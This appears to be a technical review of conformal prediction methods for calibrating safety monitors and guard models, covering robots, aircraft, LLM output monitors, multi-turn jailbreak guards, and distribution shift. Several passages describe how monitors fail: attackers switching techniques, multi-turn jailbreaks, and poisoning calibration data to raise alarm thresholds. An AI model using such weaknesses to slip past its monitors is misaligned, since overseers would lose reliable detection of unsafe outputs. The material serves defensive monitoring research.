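The operator can also use p-values to set different responses for different levels of suspicion. In ConformalGuard, emails with a p-value above 0.10 go through, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, and those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist. The system blocks the rest automatically. If exchangeability holds, at most 10% of legitimate emails are sent for review or blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked.

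An operator who wants to limit both misses and false alarms can compute a threshold for each. If the score separates safe from unsafe cases well, the miss-rate threshold is higher than the false-alarm threshold, and a value between them meets both limits. If the score separates the cases poorly, the order reverses and no single threshold meets both limits. The operator then has to give up one limit, find a better score, or send cases that score between the two thresholds to a person.

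### One limit for a whole trajectory

Most monitors score a flight, drive or conversation repeatedly. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Scores at neighbouring steps usually rise and fall together, so the real figure may be lower, but the per-step rate alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

The solution is to give each trajectory a single score, the highest danger score it reaches. The monitor raises an alarm during a trajectory exactly when this score passes the threshold. So if the operator calibrates on the highest scores of *m* safe trajectories, the rule limits the share of safe trajectories with any false alarm. The trajectories must be exchangeable, but the steps within each can depend on one another in any way.

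A car's danger score may peak at the moment of impact, when an alarm is useless. The operator should therefore cut off each unsafe trajectory at the last moment when a warning would still help, and use the highest score up to that point.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot, often in simulation, and stop any run that looked unsafe. They represented each unsafe run by the state at which the person stopped it, called the error state. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance *r* of a known error state. The user chooses how to measure distance.

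To find *r*, the method computes the distance from each of the *N* error states to the nearest other one, sorts these distances, and takes the ⌈(1 − ε)(*N* + 1)⌉-th smallest. With 25 error states and ε = 0.1, that is the 24th. The guarantee holds even though the same states are used to build and calibrate the monitor, which would normally void it. Full conformal prediction would add the new state to the list before measuring the distances, and the extra state can only bring the others' nearest neighbours closer. The simpler calculation therefore gives a distance at least as large as the exact one, so the monitor catches at least as many error states. Reusing the states is useful when there are only about 25 unsafe runs, too few to set some aside for calibration.

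The method limits the share of unsafe runs that pass without an alert, provided new runs come from the same robot controller under the same starting conditions. Feldman and colleagues also changed a quadcopter's controller to switch to a backup mode when the planned path entered the flagged region. They tested the modified controller in 30 flights across six navigation tasks. After the switch, the quadcopter follows paths that weren't in the calibration runs, so the original guarantee doesn't cover them.

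The aircraft monitor in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* builds on this method. Test pilots fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose dynamics are still uncertain, and they need a warning early enough to abort. The researchers simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly drawn aircraft parameters and counted a flight as unsafe once its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. A linear model predicts the state a quarter of a second ahead, and the danger score rises as this prediction gets closer to known unsafe states and farther from safe ones.

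The method limits the share of unsafe flights with no alert a quarter of a second before failure. The researchers built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, and few safe flights set off an alarm. The monitor did worse without the prediction step. Only a score computed directly from the predicted sideways acceleration separated safe from unsafe flights better, but that score requires a safety rule that can be written as a formula.

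With 50 unsafe flights, the strictest limit on missed dangers that the monitor can meet without constant alarms is 1/51, or about 2%. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft's parameters are a random draw from the simulated range. The test flights were simulated in the same way, so the results don't test that assumption.

### Conformal risk control

The miss-rate rule counts every miss equally, although missing a request for weapons instructions is worse than missing an insult. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size up to a maximum *B*. Let λ measure how cautious the monitor is, so that a larger λ means a lower alarm threshold. Let *R̂*(λ) be the average loss on the *n* calibration cases. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

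$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

The second term assumes that the new case causes the largest possible loss. If the operator also knew the new case's actual loss, they could choose the smallest λ that kept the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases at or below α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss at that setting would be at most α. The actual rule assumes the largest possible loss for the new case, so it never chooses a less cautious setting than this one. More caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

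For example, an operator could count a missed weapons request as 1 and a missed insult as 0.1. With 99 unsafe prompts and α = 0.05, the losses on the calibration set may total at most 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. That allows four missed weapons requests, 40 missed insults, or some mixture. If every miss counts as 1, the formula reduces to the miss-rate rule.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, where the loss was the share of a gut polyp's pixels that the model failed to mark. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10%, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many individual splits exceeded the limit, which is expected because the guarantee applies only to the average.

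The method requires exchangeable cases and a loss that never increases as the monitor becomes more cautious. Misses satisfy the second condition. A combined loss that counts both misses and false alarms doesn't, because extra caution reduces misses but increases false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without the second condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum *B*, whatever limit the operator chose. One fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but the resulting monitor is useful only if the original loss nearly met the condition already.

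### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already removed the condition in a different way. It treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests and guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the operator's one calibration set, the true risk is at most α.

1. List the candidate settings, such as 100 possible alarm thresholds.
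2. For each setting, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is acceptable.
3. Keep the settings that pass a correction for multiple tests, which holds the chance of accepting even one bad setting to δ.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the p-value comes from two inequalities that bound how far a sample average can fall below the true average:

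$$p = \min\Bigl\{ e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e\cdot P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le \lceil n\hat R\rceil\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

$$h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Here Bin(*n*, α) is the number of misses in *n* cases when each has a probability α of being missed. If the monitor misses none of the *n* unsafe examples, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ. With 299 examples and α = 1%, this is just under 0.05, matching the earlier table. A single miss among the 299 raises the p-value to 0.41.

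The correction in the third step can require many more unsafe examples. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 thresholds and δ = 0.05, each threshold needs a p-value of at most 0.0005, which takes 757 unsafe examples without a miss instead of 299. Fixed sequence testing avoids this increase by testing each setting at the full level δ. The operator orders the settings from most to least cautious before looking at the calibration data, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

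The operator can then choose any accepted setting, such as the one with the fewest false alarms on the same data. The method also works for several risks at once, or for a monitor with more than one adjustable threshold. However, it requires cases drawn independently from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and its settings are usually more cautious than those of conformal risk control.

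### Stopping a language model in mid-answer

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of guarantee to text as a model produces it. A second model, the verifier, scores the output after every step, and the monitor stops the output the first time the score crosses a threshold. The CRC Monitor sets the threshold by conformal risk control, and a stricter version, UCB, gives a high-probability guarantee. Both limit the share of safe outputs that the monitor ever interrupts, assuming that whole outputs are exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

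They compared these monitors with e-valuator, a more complex system that learns how scores change over time and accumulates evidence at each step. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%.

| Task | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Share of output before the alarm (CRC Monitor / e-valuator) |
|---|---|---|---|
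| Wrong maths solutions, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% / 40% |
| Wrong maths solutions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% / 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm dataset | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% / 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% / 55% |

The difference between the last two rows comes mostly from the verifier. For FineHarm, the researchers used a model fine-tuned to detect harm in unfinished text from that dataset. For the red-teaming conversations, they used Llama Guard, a general guard model. The false-alarm guarantee held in both cases, but catching 32% of harmful conversations is not much better than chance. A monitor that stopped 20% of all conversations at random would also meet a 20% false-alarm limit and would catch 20% of the harmful ones.

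Using a score that takes little compute had a similar effect on the maths problems. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the language model's own word probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

The researchers also calibrated the monitor on wrong solutions alone to limit misses. Misses stayed within the limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5. E-valuator has no equivalent setting, because its test controls only false alarms.

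### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker can lead a chatbot towards a forbidden answer over several harmless-looking turns. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) limits the share of such attacks that succeed. Its calibration set consists of malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the chatbot first gives a jailbroken reply. The method uses the least cautious threshold that stops enough of these conversations before the user sees that reply. For a new malicious conversation, the chance that a jailbroken reply reaches the user is then at most the chosen limit.

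This guarantee limits the miss rate for whole conversations. It requires the conversations to be exchangeable but allows an attacker to adapt from turn to turn within each one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet the exchangeability condition by hiring red teams at random from a pool, which works if future attackers resemble that pool.

Tests of the method used conversations in which one language model attacked another with 13 known strategies on ten topics, along with conversations based on attacks written by people. Across 78 combinations of dataset, guard model and setting, the tests found no violation of the guarantee beyond what chance would explain. The guarantee also held with calibration sets of only 15 to 60 conversations. By the sample-size rule, however, 15 conversations can't support a limit stricter than 1/16, or about 6%, unless the system refuses to answer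 at all.

How many harmless conversations a monitor must refuse to limit missed attacks depends heavily on the type of attack. Zhang and colleagues also compared guard models when each was set to refuse 5% of harmless conversations. The best version of Conf-Guard missed 3.8% of automated attacks on GPT-5 and 10.1% of those on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It missed 19.8% of human-written attacks, and 47.2% when the researchers had instructed the target model to comply. The best existing guard model missed 31.4% and 56.2% of these human-written attacks, respectively. An operator who wanted to miss no more than 10% of human-written attacks would therefore have to refuse more than 5% of harmless conversations.

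Part of the improvement over existing guard models came from a second score, which measures how far a turn lies from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless turns. When the researchers calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most comparisons but not all.

### Limits on a guard model's own score

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies Learn then Test to a system that both detects and repairs unsafe text. A guard model checks each claim as soon as the language model completes it. If the claim looks too risky, the system deletes it and the language model tries again. The adjustable setting is how clearly safe a claim must look to be kept.

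The method gives a high-probability upper limit on the system's risk and can identify settings that keep the risk below a chosen limit. Kang and colleagues set the limit at 0.10 and tested harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench with attack strings added. The measured risk was below 0.10 for every setting they evaluated. Checking claims one by one took about 7 seconds per prompt, compared with over 40 for generating ten full answers and keeping the safest.

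The guarantee is weaker than it first appears for two reasons. One theorem limits only the average risk, because the inequalities in its proof concern averages, although it is worded as a limit on the risk of each output. More importantly, "risk" here means the probability of "unsafe" that the guard model assigns, and the same model is also used to choose which claims to delete. Harmful text that the guard model scores as safe therefore passes the filter and also counts as low-risk in the guarantee. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, the confidence of Llama Guard 3, one of the guard models used here, was off by 9.5 points on average, which is about as large as the limit itself.

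### How long until the first unsafe reply

A chatbot that answers a prompt safely once may still answer it unsafely on the thousandth attempt. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, give each prompt a lower bound on the number of replies it takes to produce the first unsafe one. They aim for bounds that hold for 90% of new prompts. If each reply to some prompt were unsafe with an independent probability of 0.001, the ideal bound would be 106, since the chance of 105 safe replies in a row is just over 90%.

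Most prompts yield no unsafe reply before the sampling budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods, known as survival analysis. A model first predicts a bound for each prompt. Davidov and colleagues then choose at random which calibration prompts to sample up to that bound, and weight each sampled prompt by one divided by its chance of selection. They use the weighted data to estimate how often the predicted bounds fail, and adjust the bounds accordingly.

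The guarantee needs independent prompts from one distribution, and the number of replies to sample for each prompt must not depend on the replies themselves. Replies to the same prompt may depend on one another. The formal statement is also weaker than a flat 90%, because it subtracts a margin that grows with the largest weight γ:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

With about 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin is 3 points if every prompt gets its full sample (γ = 1). It rises to 15 points if some prompts have only a one-in-ten chance of selection (γ = 10), which lowers the guarantee to about 75%.

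In practice the bounds did better than that. Davidov and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to generate about 30 million replies from 99,442 sentences in the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget they tried, while a simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. A reply counted as unsafe if a toxicity classifier scored it above 0.5.

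## What does the guarantee leave out when its assumptions hold?

Marginal coverage is an average over cases, so a monitor can meet its target overall and still fail badly on one kind of case. Suppose 95% of a chat service's prompts are in English and 5% are in Swahili, and the operator sets a coverage target of 90%. If the prediction sets contain the true answer for 94% of the English prompts but only 14% of the Swahili ones, overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 90%, which meets the target.

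A limit on the miss rate has the same weakness. If weapons requests make up 5% of unsafe prompts, a monitor can miss 60% of them and 2% of the rest and still have an overall miss rate just under 5%.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured a gap of this kind in a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate averaged 5.75%, close to the target, but it was 3.64% on legitimate email and 9.06% on spam.

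### No useful method covers every single case

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each input separately. This is conditional coverage:

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}=x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) and work by Vovk prove that no method can guarantee 1 − α coverage for each individual input, under every possible distribution, and still give useful answers. If the answer is a number and no exact input ever recurs, the prediction intervals must be infinitely long. If the answer comes from a fixed list, every answer on the list must be in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the input. With α = 0.1, a guard model's sets would contain "safe" at least 90% of the time and "unsafe" at least 90% of the time. An operator could meet the same guarantee without reading the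 prompt by returning both answers 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

The proof compares two situations that produce almost the same calibration data. Suppose that in the first, a method leaves out "unsafe" 15% of the time for a cluster of prompts that accounts for one prompt in a million. A calibration set of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of containing any of them. The second situation is identical, except that every prompt in the cluster is unsafe. The calibration data are almost always the same, so the method still leaves out "unsafe" about 15% of the time, and coverage in the cluster is only about 85%. A method that achieves 90% coverage in such clusters in every situation can therefore never leave out "unsafe" more than 10% of the time, and the same goes for "safe".

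An input that recurs often is an exception, because the operator can calibrate on its earlier appearances. Text is discrete, so every prompt could recur, but the argument works almost unchanged for any prompt too rare to appear in the calibration set. If similar inputs have similar answers, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches conditional coverage as the dataset grows, although they warn that it doesn't suit inputs with many dimensions.

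*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average answer at a given input. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, that average is the probability that a particular prompt is unsafe, which is the number an operator would most want.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies a weaker requirement, that coverage be 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to aim for overall coverage of 1 − αδ. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the target is 99.5%. Errors then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group that makes up 10% of cases, the error rate in that group is at most 5%.

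Barber and colleagues proved that no method does much better. In this example, the intervals must average at least 0.95 times the length of the shortest intervals with 99.5% coverage. If the model's errors are normally distributed, 99.5% intervals are 43% longer than 95% intervals. The requirement is demanding because it applies to every conceivable group, including one made up largely of cases the method gets wrong.

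### Calibrating by group

The simplest way to get a guarantee for groups chosen in advance is to compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration examples, since the rank argument also works within a group. When Vovk calibrated separately on legitimate email and spam, the error rates became 5.10% and 5.15%. Errors fell on spam but rose on legitimate email, and the share of messages that got both answers rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. The miss-rate rule uses this method, with the unsafe cases as the group.

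However, every group needs enough examples of its own. Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 examples. If a group makes up 5% of traffic, an operator who labels prompts at random has to label about 2,000 to get 100 from that group. A 1% limit on the miss rate for each of seven kinds of danger requires at least 99 unsafe examples of each kind, or 693 in total.

Separate thresholds also require groups that don't overlap. A prompt can be in Swahili, contain code and ask about weapons, and ten such yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow overlapping groups. In their method, the threshold for a case is the sum of one adjustable term for each group it belongs to. The terms minimise the pinball loss, which for a threshold θ and a nonconformity score *S* is

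$$\max\bigl\{\alpha(\theta-S),\; (1-\alpha)(S-\theta)\bigr\}.$$

With α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount. A single threshold therefore has the lowest total loss when about 90% of the scores lie below it. When each group has its own term, about 90% of the scores within each group must lie below the threshold. The new case's score is unknown, so the method tries each candidate answer in turn and adds the resulting score to the calibration scores, as full conformal prediction does.

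Coverage in every group *G* is then at least 1 − α. If the scores have no ties, it is at most

$$1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(G)}.$$

With 20 groups and 1,000 calibration examples, the last term is 40 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of cases. This upper limit is then no constraint, and the sets for that group could include every answer. With 10,000 examples, the term falls to 4 points.

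Gibbs and colleagues also extend the guarantee from groups to any reweighting of the inputs within a class the operator chooses, such as a mix with more night-time driving. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this as a partial way around the impossibility result. A richer class requires more data, and once the adjustable terms outnumber the calibration examples, the method returns every possible answer. Penalizing complicated thresholds avoids this, but coverage can then fall below 1 − α by an amount the method estimates.

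The operator still has to specify the class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that this was hard for two collections of real and corrupted images, so its experiments used a generic class.

Similar limits apply to guaranteeing coverage for every group of similar cases, where a group is all the cases within some distance of a given point. Barber and colleagues proved that if the inputs have at least 2*n* + 1 dimensions, where *n* is the number of examples, no method does better than the crude approach of aiming for 1 − αδ coverage. If an operator measures similarity with 4,096 internal activations of a guard model, this result applies to any dataset of up to 2,047 examples.

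To limit the miss rate for each language, an operator needs groups defined by both input and label, such as unsafe prompts in Swahili. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides a guarantee for such groups even when they overlap. The guarantee's margin of error is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so a group half as common needs about four times as much data for the same margin.

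People often misread these guarantees. The blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* criticises a *Nature Medicine* commentary for saying that conformal prediction provides "personalized measures of uncertainty". It also criticises sceptics who write as if conformal methods could offer only marginal coverage.

### What an alarm means

A limit on the miss rate or the false-alarm rate doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be real. That also depends on the base rate π, the share of all cases that are unsafe. With a miss rate ε and a false-alarm rate α, the share of alarms that are real is

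$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

If one case in 10,000 is unsafe and a monitor has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, only 0.94% of its alarms are real. Catching every unsafe case would raise that share to only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, and calibrating a conformal threshold that strict takes at least 10,500 safe examples.

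*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) directly limits the share of errors among selected cases. Its method selects language model outputs that a user can trust and keeps the expected share of bad outputs among them, called the false discovery rate, at or below α. The method has four steps.

1. Collect prompts with reference answers, and label each of the model's outputs as good or bad by comparing it with the reference.
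2. Use some of these outputs to train a predictor of whether an output is good, based on features such as how well the model's repeated answers agree. Keep the other *n* outputs for calibration.
3. For each of *m* new outputs, count the bad calibration outputs that the predictor scores at least as high, and compute

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration outputs with an equal or higher score}\}}{n+1}.$$

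4. Sort the *m* p-values, find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most α*k*/*m*, and select those *k* outputs. This is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once.

The count in step 3 includes only bad outputs, but the denominator includes all the calibration outputs, so the p-value reflects how common bad outputs are. The chance that a new output is bad and also has a p-value of at most *t* is no more than *t*. Suppose there are 500 new outputs, α is 10%, and the procedure selects 200 of them. The cut-off is then 0.1 × 200/500 = 0.04. On average, at most 500 × 0.04 = 20 bad outputs fall below a cut-off of 0.04, which is 10% of the 200 selected. (The full proof also allows for the fact that the cut-off depends on the data.)

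Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older language models, and the false discovery rate stayed within the limit for both. At a limit of 5%, the method selected about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. When they instead selected answers by the model's own stated probability of being right, the false discovery rate exceeded the limit and they still found fewer correct answers. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for good results on trivia and on reports generated from chest X-rays.

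A monitor could use the same procedure to select cases for an alarm, counting false alarms as errors. But rare dangers again require a lot of data. If one case in 10,000 is unsafe and half the alarms must be real, the monitor can flag only about two cases in 10,000, so the p-value cut-off is 0.5 × 2/10,000, or 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the operator needs about 10,000 calibration cases before the monitor can raise any alarm. The procedure also doesn't limit how many unsafe cases the monitor misses.

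### Wrong labels

The guarantee applies to the labels that people or programs assign, which may differ from the truth. If the labellers would make the same mistakes on new cases, exchangeability holds and the guarantee is valid, but the error rate it limits is measured against those labels rather than the truth.

Suppose labellers overlook 10% of unsafe prompts because the danger is subtle, and the guard model also gives these prompts low scores. An operator who calibrates on the recognised unsafe prompts with a 5% limit on the miss rate misses 5% of those and all of the overlooked ones. The true miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. More examples from the same labellers don't help, and a test with their labels would show a miss rate of 5%. If labellers instead mark harmless prompts as unsafe, they add low scores to the calibration set, which lowers the threshold and causes extra false alarms.

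A few errors can also ruin a limit on false alarms. Say an operator calibrates on 1,000 supposedly safe prompts with a limit of 1%, and 20 of them are in fact unsafe and have the highest scores. The threshold is the 991st smallest score, which belongs to one of those 20. Eleven of the 20 score at or below it, so the monitor would miss more than half of such prompts. (An attacker who can add examples to the calibration set could cause this deliberately.)

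Automatic labelling has a similar problem. In the X-ray experiment, Gui and colleagues used a program that extracts findings from text, and counted a generated report as good if at least 12 of 14 findings matched a radiologist's report. They note that the program's score can disagree with human evaluation. The guarantee therefore limits the share of reports that the program would count as bad, which may differ from the share that a doctor would reject.

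### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

The proofs also assume that the operator fixes the score and the error rate before looking at the calibration data. For example, an operator might test ten monitors on 50 unsafe examples and keep the best. If each monitor actually misses 10% of unsafe cases, it has a 3.4% chance of missing at most one of the 50. If their errors are independent, there is a 29% chance that at least one monitor appears to have a miss rate of 2% or less.

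Choosing the error rate after seeing the results is a subtler form of the same mistake. An operator might compute thresholds for miss-rate limits of 1%, 2% and 5%, then keep the strictest one that doesn't cause too many false alarms. If the calibration set happens to contain few low-scoring unsafe examples, all three thresholds will be too high, so false alarms will be rare. The operator is then most likely to adopt a strict limit when the monitor is most likely to exceed it.

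Using fresh examples for the final calibration solves both problems, and so does correcting for the number of options, as in Learn then Test. Experts can overlook the need for these safeguards. Kotte (2026) discloses in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that an earlier version of the study searched a full grid of thresholds without a valid rule for choosing among them. The published results test the thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.

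### Targets that no useful threshold can meet

Kotte asks when a system can limit its errors by releasing only the outputs whose confidence scores pass a threshold. The average loss among released outputs must be at most α.

Sometimes this forces the system to withhold a large share of its outputs, however good the method. Let μ be the average loss over all outputs, *M* the largest possible loss, and *p* the share of outputs released. Released outputs add at most α*p* to the overall average, and withheld ones add at most *M*(1 − *p*). So μ ≤ α*p* + *M*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

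$$\text{share withheld} \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

Kotte computed this minimum for several tasks with a target of 10%. The losses below are averages over five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Average loss | Minimum share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields into JSON, a data format | 3.3% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice humanities questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
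| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Questions from web searches (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

A system reaches the minimum only if its score ranks outputs perfectly and enough of the bad outputs have the maximum loss. If the score is pure noise, the released outputs are as bad as the withheld ones at every threshold, so the system must withhold everything. The scores in the experiments were often close to noise. The best general score, agreement among repeated answers, ranked a good output above a bad one 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Several others were close to the 50% expected from noise on most tasks.

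The system must also have enough data to show that a threshold meets the target. Kotte compared three ways of doing so with 90% confidence. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin to the measured loss that depends only on the number of released calibration outputs, *n*:

$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R̂* is the measured loss, and δ, the permitted chance of a wrong certificate, is 10%. The empirical Bernstein bound uses a smaller margin when losses vary little, but adds a term that matters in small samples.

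The third method, e-CRC, works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each calibration output that the loss will be below α. If the true average loss is α or more, the stake isn't expected to grow, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. e-CRC therefore certifies the threshold if the stake reaches 10.

The table shows how many released outputs, with no errors among them, each method needs to certify a 10% target, calculated from the formulas. It also shows how many of Kotte's 716 configurations each method certified. Each configuration combined one of six models, one of eight datasets, a confidence score and a target between 5% and 20%.

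| Method | Error-free outputs needed | Configurations certified |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 72 (10.1%) |
| e-CRC | 49 | 80 (11.2%) |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data, although the guarantee allows each a 10% chance of doing so. This suggests that the methods are too cautious. With the p-value from Learn then Test, only 22 error-free outputs are needed to certify the same target. When Kotte tried it, 6 of 479 certified configurations exceeded their targets on test data, well within the permitted rate. Loose bounds therefore explain some of the failures to certify, but most of the difficulty comes from the tasks. Kotte also combined several scores into one, which improved the ranking slightly but certified no configuration that a single score had not.

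Looser targets made certification easier. With a 40% target, the best method certified 28% of the configurations for finding names, 19% for multiple-choice questions, 13% for open questions and nearly all of those for JSON. Larger models also made certification easier because their average loss was lower. A 72-billion-parameter model could find names in news text within a 30% target without withholding any outputs. At a 10% target, it would have had to withhold at least 15.6% of them.

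For rare dangers, the quality of the score matters much more than this minimum. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe and the operator wants at most 0.1% of released replies to be unsafe. Under the formula, the operator has to withhold only 0.9% of replies, assuming the monitor ranks every unsafe reply above every safe one. If the score is pure noise, the operator can meet the target only by withholding every reply.

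## What happens when deployment data differ from calibration data?

Conformal guarantees hold only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration set. After a distribution shift, coverage can drop well below the target, and an operator who isn't labelling new cases may not notice. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Australian electricity data, the coverage of 90% prediction intervals stayed far below 90% for a long time.

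### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber and colleagues limit the loss in terms of total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. It equals the smallest share of cases someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If 5% of a chat service's traffic switches to a kind of prompt the service had never received before, the distance between the old and new traffic is 0.05.

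To get the bound, imagine swapping the new case with the *i*-th calibration example. Let *d*ᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the full list of *n* + 1 scores before and after the swap. Under exchangeability the swap makes no difference, so every *d*ᵢ is zero. In general,

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

If the cases are independent, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the *i*-th example and the new case. For the chat service, the loss is at most 10 points, so coverage is at least 80% with a 90% target. Because all the calibration examples come from one distribution, a direct argument gives a tighter bound. The probability that the true answer scores above any given threshold differs by at most 0.05 between the old and new traffic, so coverage is at least 85%. The general bound is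 more useful under gradual drift, when each calibration example may come from a slightly different distribution.

The general bound also suggests a way to limit the damage. The operator gives each calibration example a fixed weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, with lower weights for examples that are probably out of date. The new case has weight 1, and the loss is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

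Suppose *d*ᵢ is 0.2 for 900 old examples and 0.02 for 99 recent ones. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 18 percentage points. Giving the old examples a weight of 0 lowers that limit to 2 points, but leaves only 99 examples to set the threshold. Giving every example a weight of 0 would eliminate the loss, but only because the method would return every possible answer. The operator must choose the weights without looking at the calibration data. On the electricity data, this kind of weighting kept coverage close to 90%.

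The bound shows that a small shift can lower coverage only by a limited amount, which helps explain why conformal methods often work on data that aren't quite exchangeable. Only changes in the scores affect coverage, so if users start writing longer prompts but the guard model's scores don't change, coverage stays the same.

However, an operator usually can't calculate the bound, because that requires knowing how the true answers score in deployment. The bound also doesn't show whether coverage will fall or rise. In an example from Barber and colleagues, coverage falls if the answers become noisier over time, because the intervals are then too narrow, and rises if they become less noisy.

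A limit on the miss rate is especially fragile because it depends only on the distribution of unsafe cases. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is unsafe, and all the attackers switch to a new technique. The total variation distance between old and new traffic is only 0.0001 overall but 1 among unsafe prompts, so the monitor could miss every unsafe prompt. Even a distance of 0.05 among unsafe prompts could raise the miss rate from 1% to 6%.

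### Reweighting for a change in inputs

If the operator knows exactly how the inputs have changed, weighting the calibration data can restore the full guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved this for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer to a given input stays the same. For example, a chat service might start to receive more Swahili prompts, with each prompt as likely to be unsafe as before. A new content policy would not be covariate shift, because it can change a prompt's correct label.

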